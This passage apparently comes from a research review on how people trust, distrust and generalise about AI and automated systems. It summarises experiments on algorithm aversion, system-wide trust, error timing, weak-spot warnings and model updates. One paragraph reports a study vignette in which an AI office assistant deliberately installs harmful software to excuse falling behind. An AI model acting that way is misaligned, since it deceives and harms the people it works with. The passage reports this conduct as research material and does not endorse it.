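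The most important difference is probably that these participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. In the business school study, people who hadn't seen the model's results were also more confident in it than in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues chose at random who saw the results, and people's preference depended on whether they had seen them, so the two findings are compatible. Someone who uses a chatbot without learning which answers were wrong is in much the same position as the participants who preferred algorithms.

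A person who revises an estimate can also move part of the way towards the advice, whereas the business school participants had to accept all ten of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) later reported that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it would replace. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, though this compares separate studies.

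The kind of task is a less likely explanation for the conflicting results. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) summarises research in which people avoid algorithms for matters of taste and personal circumstances but accept them for objective ones. That difference is unlikely to explain the conflict, because both sets of experiments used numerical tasks.

### One faulty instrument among several

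Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study judged the model on the same task where they had seen it fail, so their reaction wasn't a horn effect. Experiments with simulated flight instruments come closer to showing one, because each instrument had its own record.

In Keller and Rice (2009), *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, 36 people did a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while they watched two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that gave advice, and the two aids differed in reliability. A fuller account of this research, *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), gives the reliability levels as 100%, 85% and 75%. Participants seemed to form one opinion of both aids together, so an unreliable aid made them trust a perfect one less. Researchers call this system-wide trust,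 as opposed to component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid by its own record.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid was half the system, so later experiments added more gauges. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges and gave participants information and feedback about the aids. This improved performance, but people still largely treated the aids as a single system. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges, with one aid that was right 70% of the time and seven that were always right. Distrust still spread to the seven, and it spread more when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults.

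Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) studied trust in four simulated drones that identified targets as friend or enemy, in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. When one drone was inaccurate, participants trusted the other three less, even though those three were always right. Participants also checked the drones' identifications more often, spent longer checking and made more mistakes overall.

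In these experiments, reliable aids generally lost less trust than the faulty one, but their loss can still be considerable. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, then to rate their trust in the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. Average trust across all five was about 1.5 standard deviations lower than in a group who imagined a flight without the failure. The drop was about 1.4 standard deviations when 120 others imagined a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. Both figures overstate the loss of trust in the working devices because they include the device that failed, which lost the most trust.

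Those ratings may also have been partly reasonable, because an airline that neglects its oxygen masks may neglect its landing gear too, and participants knew nothing else about either. The gauge and drone experiments are better evidence of mistaken judgment, because people in them could learn that the other aids were always right.

### When distrust stays with the faulty part

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews several attempts to keep distrust from spreading from one component to others. Giving four drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes didn't help. But in experiments by Lee and Moray in the 1990s, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant lost trust in a faulty subsystem without losing trust in the others. Those experiments lasted several days, whereas most of the other experiments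 lasted about an hour. Many of the experiments in which distrust spread also put people under time pressure or gave them a second task. Long experience and a lighter workload may therefore help people judge each component separately, but nobody has varied both in one experiment.

Lopez and colleagues tried giving each part of a system its own voice. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms. Half used one voice assistant for every room, and the rest used a different assistant for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living room lights worked only 60% of the time. The table shows average trust, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after the change.

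| | Living room | Average of the other three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 → 21 | 46 → 65 |
| Four voices | 45 → 24 | 45 → 42 |

With four voices, trust clearly fell only for the living room, and the small fall for the other rooms could have been chance. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose by about 20 points. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed opinions of the rest, but the rise is the opposite of a horn effect. The working lights may have seemed better next to the faulty ones. In the farming experiment, an AI's success on a hard crop may have stood out in the same way against its failure on an easy one.

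Trust may also have risen because people were learning that the lights were reliable, since an average of 46 is a low score for lights that had never failed. A group whose lights all kept working would have shown how much trust rises with experience alone. The voices had no reliable effect on how often people used the assistants, so this is evidence only about stated trust.

### Blaming one AI for another's failure

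Distrust can also spread between unconnected systems. Longoni and colleagues gave people news stories about a mistake by a government agency. In one, Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

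| Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 Americans, nationally representative | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks | 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The difference was about half a point in the first three studies and slightly larger in the fourth. Knowing about AI didn't seem to reduce the difference. The technology workers showed the same pattern, and in the fourth study, people's scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms didn't affect the result.

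None of these four studies had a control group that read about no failure, so people may have expected algorithms to do worse even before reading the story. The fourth study partly addressed this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong. It also found that people thought algorithms were more alike than human officials were (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), which statistically accounted for the difference. In a further experiment, the difference disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms, or the officials, had little in common. If a general dislike of algorithms had caused the difference, it should have remained.

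Longoni and colleagues call the effect overgeneralisation, because American agencies buy or build their systems separately. Generalising from one of today's chatbots to another can be more justified, because two products may run on the same underlying model and would then probably share its faults. Different models can also fail on the same question. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and 15 got the same spatial question wrong. One AI's failure is therefore useful evidence about another AI on the same task, but much weaker evidence about different tasks.

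A moral failure by one AI can also lower people's opinion of other AIs. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software. The bad behaviour lowered participants' moral opinion of chatbot assistants in general about as much as it lowered their moral opinion of human assistants in general.

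In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and people judged AIs or humans as a whole. One AI's misconduct still damaged the moral standing of all AIs, but one person's misconduct didn't damage that of all humans. This fits the idea that people see AI systems as very similar. People also have a lifetime of evidence about humanity, so one bad human assistant should hardly change their opinion of humans in general. The experiments measured moral judgements of an imaginary case, and people who think worse of AI's morals may still trust it to do arithmetic.

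### Does it matter when an AI fails, and how?

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied the timing and seriousness of one error. The 364 participants watched an AI sort 14 images, either for threats to military security or for content harmful to children on social media. The AI wrongly flagged a harmless image at the start, the end, a random point or not at all. A separate group had rated beforehand how serious each mistake would be.

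Trust was lowest when a serious error came last, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, trust was about 0.85 points lower after a serious final error than after no errors. The social media setting showed no reliable differences.

A late error may matter more because people remember it better, or because the AI has no chance to recover. Some participants who saw an early error on social media said that the correct answers afterwards had won them over. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The combined effect of timing and seriousness is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = .08) when the researchers left out the groups who saw no error, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. Earlier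 robot experiments had conflicting results on timing, with late failures doing more damage in one and serious early failures doing more in another.

That AI was a scripted image classifier, and evidence from generative AI is more limited. Strange errors put parents off a chatbot more than understandable ones did. However, errors on easy diagrams reduced what people would pay for a drawing tool hardly more than errors on hard ones did. People also seem to generalise more readily from a language model's wrong answers than from its right ones.

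How easily people notice an error may matter as much as how serious it is, because a failure that goes unnoticed can't lower trust. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) asked people how noticeable and how serious they found five kinds of failure by AI agents, and how likely they were to delegate similar tasks again. A horn effect would also make people less willing to delegate different tasks, so detecting one would require a separate question about those tasks.

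### The cost of leaving, and when it is worth paying

People can lose out by rejecting a good system. In the business school study, those who bet on themselves could expect to earn $1.38 instead of $1.78, a loss of 22%. In the airline study, the loss was about 40%. People who never chose the system can lose out too. Longoni and colleagues found that news of an algorithm's failure can make people less inclined to apply for public services, so some may miss benefits they are entitled to.

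When one failure makes people reject an uneven AI, much of the loss comes from tasks unrelated to that failure. The tenant's chatbot got 95% of letters right but only 65% of meter readings. If a wrong reading makes the tenant give up the chatbot entirely, the tenant avoids more bad readings but also loses its help with letters.

Leaving can still be reasonable, depending partly on how much evidence a person already has. Suppose two people both believe that an AI is right 95% of the time, and both would stop using it below 90%. One person's belief is worth 100 past answers and the other's only 4. After one error, their estimates should be

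(100 × 0.95) / 101 = 94%

(4 × 0.95) / 5 = 76%

The experienced user should stay, while the newcomer has good reason to stop, at least until more evidence arrives.

The cost of errors matters as well. Suppose that each right answer saves £1 and each wrong one costs £40. An AI that is right 95% of the time is then worth, per answer,

0.95 × £1 − 0.05 × £40 = −£1.05

Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong should reject this AI, even though 95% of its answers are right. If a 30p check would catch every error, the AI would be worth 95p − 30p = 65p per answer, and rejecting it would be a mistake. Rejecting it would also be a mistake if all the errors fell on one recognisable kind of task, because the user could stop using it for that kind of task. Rejecting an AI entirely makes most sense when its errors are expensive, hard to predict and hard to check.

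It can also be reasonable to reject several parts of a system because one has failed. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one subsystem becomes unreliable, an operator may be right to stop using all of them. The same applies to an AI agent that builds each step on earlier ones, since a wrong figure at the start can make all the later results wrong.

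People who stop using an AI because of a fault may stay away even after a new version fixes it, since they no longer see its results and may never learn of the fix. People who keep using the AI see more of its results and may notice that they have trusted it too much.

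## What helps people judge an uneven system task by task?

Teaching people which kinds of task an AI gets wrong can help them use it better, but the gains are modest and don't appear on every task. Confidence scores, general warnings and long experience have worked less well, and some displays have led people to check less.

The tenant needs to judge the chatbot's letters separately from its meter readings. Gans's example of the walker who could see the pylons shows how valuable such local knowledge would be. In practice, someone has to find the system's weak spots first and then describe them in a way users can act on.

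### Telling users where the system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short warnings about an AI's weak spots. Their 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. Each person judged 30 items alone, with an AI's answers, or with both the answers and the warnings.

The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, 40% of a second group of five and 20% of a third group. In the bird task, for example, the third group consisted of two similar woodpeckers. The warnings appeared only beside items from the second and third groups and gave the AI's error rate for that kind of item.

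On the reviews, people who had both the AI and the warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. On the satellite photographs, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, the AI made no reliable difference to accuracy, with or without the warnings.

The warnings worked most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who had the AI's answers without warnings did worse on them than people with no AI, and the warnings removed that loss. The warnings didn't help with the groups of reviews where the AI was weak. Participants learned that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. They could have been right about 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer, since each review was either real or fake, but their accuracy on those reviews did not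 reliably improve. Their overall gain came mainly from following the AI more on the ordinary reviews, perhaps because the lack of a warning reassured them.

People who got warnings did not reliably do better than people who used the same AI without warnings on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings also had no reliable effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

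Warnings like these require someone to find the weak groups first. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their algorithm looked for clusters of similar cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each cluster by comparing cases inside it with similar ones outside. In training, users tried an example from each cluster, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the description with advice on whether to use the AI for such cases.

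The researchers tried this on two tasks: looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs and answering exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some people also received live recommendations about when to use the AI.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
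| People with AI and live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, training and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Training raised accuracy by 5.4 points on the traffic lights and had no effect on the exam questions. It may not have helped there partly because the AI was so much better than people that following it was usually right. Some of GPT-3.5's explanations also included a statement that it couldn't answer, so even without training, people could tell when to doubt it.

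It's also unclear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practised on traffic light examples from clusters chosen by a different algorithm, without reading any descriptions, and reached 80.4%. The difference between that and 82.6% could easily be chance. But in the researchers' earlier work, where participants had to describe the AI's weak spots themselves, only half got them right, and those people performed better.

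General information about a system's limits seems to help less. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One showed that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then judged 15 predictions. This demonstration had a small and inconsistent effect on trust calibration compared with an introduction that had no examples. It made no difference whether the other introductions used examples where the AI was confident or unconfident.

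The set of 15 cases that a person saw explained 6.4% of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, while the introductions explained 5.4%. For how well calibrated that trust was, the figures were about 31% and 3%, but this gap exaggerates the influence of the cases. The researchers measured calibration by comparing trust with the AI's performance on those same cases, so calibration would differ between sets even if everyone trusted the AI equally.

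A description can also change behaviour without containing any information about accuracy. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students feedback on a practice job interview, telling them it came from an AI when the researchers had prepared it themselves. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the system from 150 interview transcripts. The rest read that it was an "advanced" Meta model trained on 63 million news articles. The second group rated their own interviews closer to the system's ratings and moved further towards those ratings after seeing them, but their stated trust was not reliably higher.

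A famous developer and a large training set are some evidence of quality, so these students weren't necessarily foolish. But such details create a general impression that can produce a halo, and product pages are full of them. Dreyfuss and Raux's plain "black box" label had the opposite effect, making people less likely to give the AI every task. Users couldn't learn from either description which tasks the system would get wrong.

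### Marking each answer

Another approach is to attach a confidence score to every answer, so users don't have to remember where the system is weak. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older model that got four of them right and four wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw red shading on individual words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

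None of the uncertainty displays made people more accurate. Average accuracy was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them. Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time instead of 67%), perhaps because they assumed the unshaded words were reliable. Scores for each step made people less likely to check elsewhere. People who saw the scores clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%.

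These results depend partly on the scores, which Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select for accuracy. The word shading came from the probability the model assigned to each word, which can be low even when the model has the fact right, because several words would do equally well. For the other two displays, the researchers asked the model to estimate its own uncertainty, and models often give overconfident estimates. A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time.

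Checking whether a score of 70% is reliable requires collecting many answers with that score and counting how many are right. This is feasible for a fixed task. Mozannar and colleagues had thousands of labelled photographs, so they could tell participants that the AI was right about 90% of images with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four.

A general chatbot receives requests that nobody has listed in advance, and many have no single right answer. Even for a meter reading, which has one right answer, somebody has to decide which past cases count as similar. The chatbot might be right about 90% of all photographs, 65% of photographs of dials and 40% of photographs of dials in a dark cupboard. All three figures could be correct, but a tenant whose meter is in a dark cupboard needs the last one, which a developer is least likely to have measured.

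Other additions to an answer can change how people feel about an AI without improving how they use it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that compares the claims in an AI's answer with the evidence in research papers. It lowered people's trust in the AI but didn't reliably change how much they relied on it.

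### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's advice. The program might ask for the user's own answer first, show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such features reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people tended to like and trust the less effective designs more, so a company that chose by customer satisfaction might remove the features that worked best. The features helped mainly people who enjoy demanding thinking.

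Asking people for a first answer doesn't make them defend it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, many students gave up right answers after talking to the AI, although those who enjoyed demanding thinking best resisted its arguments.

Forced checks also take time. Suppose that each check takes 30 seconds and catches every error, so that checking 100 answers takes 50 minutes. If the chatbot gets 95% of letters and 65% of meter readings right, the user spends ten minutes for each bad letter caught, but less than a minute and a half for each bad reading. It makes sense to force checks only on the readings, but a designer can do this only if they know which task is the weak one.

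Another option is to interrupt people only when their trust seems too high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that over-reliance was highest when users rated their trust at 9 or 10, and under-reliance was highest when they rated it below 5. A program could ask users to take a second look when their trust is high and offer reasons supporting the AI's answer when it is low. If the AI is excellent at the task, though, high trust is correct and the interruption wastes time.

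### Predictable errors and withheld answers

Developers can also make a system easier to judge by changing where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also work out the label themselves, which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

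Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted everything would therefore make, on average,

0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per object

If Marvin's errors were all on blue squares, a player who noticed could reject those and accept the rest, earning 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. All of Marvin's value in this game came from players knowing where it failed. They learned this more easily when the errors followed a simple rule and when that rule had few or no exceptions.

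Nobody yet knows how to make a general chatbot's errors follow a pattern as simple as the blue squares, and the isolated failures that Kelly and colleagues found were far from that simple.

If errors can't be made predictable, the system could withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. An AI estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. On the conditions where its predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions.

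For other clinicians, the program replaced those predictions with a message that the model was deferring to them, which restored part of the lost accuracy. However, clinicians who saw the message wrongly left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they were instructed not to.

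The experiment also tested the AI under favorable conditions. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the program hid every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and will show some of the wrong ones.

### Experience and AI literacy

Experience can help people judge an uneven system task by task if they find out which answers were right. Jones and colleagues, in their first experiment, gave 123 students the correct answer after each conversation with an AI. The table shows how often the AI persuaded students who had disagreed with it.

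| The AI's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% |

With feedback, students' reliance on the AI became more appropriate within four conversations, though a third of them still followed an AI that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, reliance didn't change systematically. The participants in the skin cancer experiment didn't learn the true diagnoses either, which may be why their calibration didn't improve over 15 cases.

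The first column also shows that knowing a subject helps people judge the AI's answers. Before the AI had a record, it was less persuasive when it was wrong than when it was right on questions where students felt sure. Across the experiments with and without feedback, it won 84% of first disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions that students were least sure about, it was no more persuasive when it was right.

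Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. The tenant might learn of a wrong meter reading months later from a strange bill, and might never learn that a letter had annoyed the landlord. People also often ask chatbots about the subjects they know least about.

There is little evidence on longer use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed beginners doing laboratory work. Between the second and eighth weeks, those using language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Regular use therefore seems to reduce optimism, at least on difficult practical work, but people with a lower opinion of a model overall may still not know which tasks to give it.

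According to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 55.5% of people who used language models at least weekly had started more than a year before. That experience may not be enough to make them well calibrated, since frequent AI users in a study by He and colleagues were no better than others at predicting an AI's choices. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for studies that follow users through repeated use and software updates.

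Lessons in AI use have had mixed results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a workshop improved how students used a language model on a science task, but hardly changed what they reported about their own skills and attitudes. Those reports didn't predict how well they did, so a questionnaire about AI literacy may say little about who can use AI well. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) found that demonstrations and extra time helped data science students write clearer prompts, but the students still had difficulty judging the output. Technical experience was the best predictor of success on their homework. A general course can teach people to check AI output, but they still need to know enough about the subject to recognise an error.

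### When an update changes the profile

Developers keep replacing AI systems, which is a problem for every remedy that relies on knowing a system's weak spots. A new version may be better on average but fail at tasks the old one did well.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the updated Marvin made errors only where the old one had, players did better than with no update. When some of its errors were new, then until players learned the new pattern, they did worse than those who kept the old version.

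The payoffs explain how a better AI can be worth less. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects that used to be safe. A player who still follows the old rule accepts 80 objects out of 100, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong:

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

The same rule used to earn $3.20. A newcomer who knew nothing about the system and accepted everything would earn $1.00, so in this case outdated knowledge of where the system is reliable is worse than no knowledge.

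Language models regress in this way too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of several small open models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old version correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved. The researchers tested possible warning signs, such as low confidence or a large change in the model's probabilities, but none worked best for every task and update. Users of a closed model can't see most of these signs. The largest models may regress less often.

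Developers can reduce the problem during training. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases that the previous version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × penalty for new errors

A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned. In tests on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, a moderate λ avoided many new errors with little loss of accuracy, while a very large one limited improvement. *MUSCLE* (2024) applied a related idea to language models by training an added component to keep the new version's answers consistent with the old one's. Without such measures, descriptions of a system's weak spots and what users have learned from experience both need revising with each release.

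### Testing one new task

Users can also test the system themselves on a small sample of the task. Suppose the tenant offers to send in gas readings for all 60 flats in the building and wants to know whether the chatbot can read the meters from photographs. The tenant reads ten meters by eye, photographs them, and finds that the chatbot gets all ten right.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is always right. If it misread a share *p* of meters, the chance of ten correct readings in a row would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest error rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

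*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 26%, or 13 wrong readings among the other 50 flats. The tenant's best guess should be much lower. By the rule used earlier for an AI with four right answers, the next reading has an 11/12 chance of being right, so about four of the 50 would be wrong.

The next table shows, for tests of different sizes, what a perfect score proves and how often a poor chatbot and a good chatbot would get it.

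| Meters tested, all read correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a chatbot with 65% accuracy gets them all right | Chance that a chatbot with 95% accuracy gets them all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 1.3% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.02% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | almost none | 5% |

A chatbot that reads only 65% of meters correctly would almost certainly make a mistake in a test of ten, but ten meters are too few to show that a chatbot is very good. A single error in ten would raise the upper bound on its error rate to 39%. Many people would find three correct readings convincing, though they prove very little.

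The calculation holds only if the ten meters are a fair sample of the 60. Ten photographs of the tenant's own meter would mostly repeat one test, and ten meters in a bright hallway would show little about meters in dark cupboards. The tenant should choose flats at random and include whatever kinds of meter and lighting turn up.

If the tenant keeps the ten photographs and the correct readings, they can rerun the test in a few minutes when the company releases a new model. Any new mistake is a reason to go back to reading the meters by eye. If the new model also gets all ten right, the upper bound on its error rate is again 26%.
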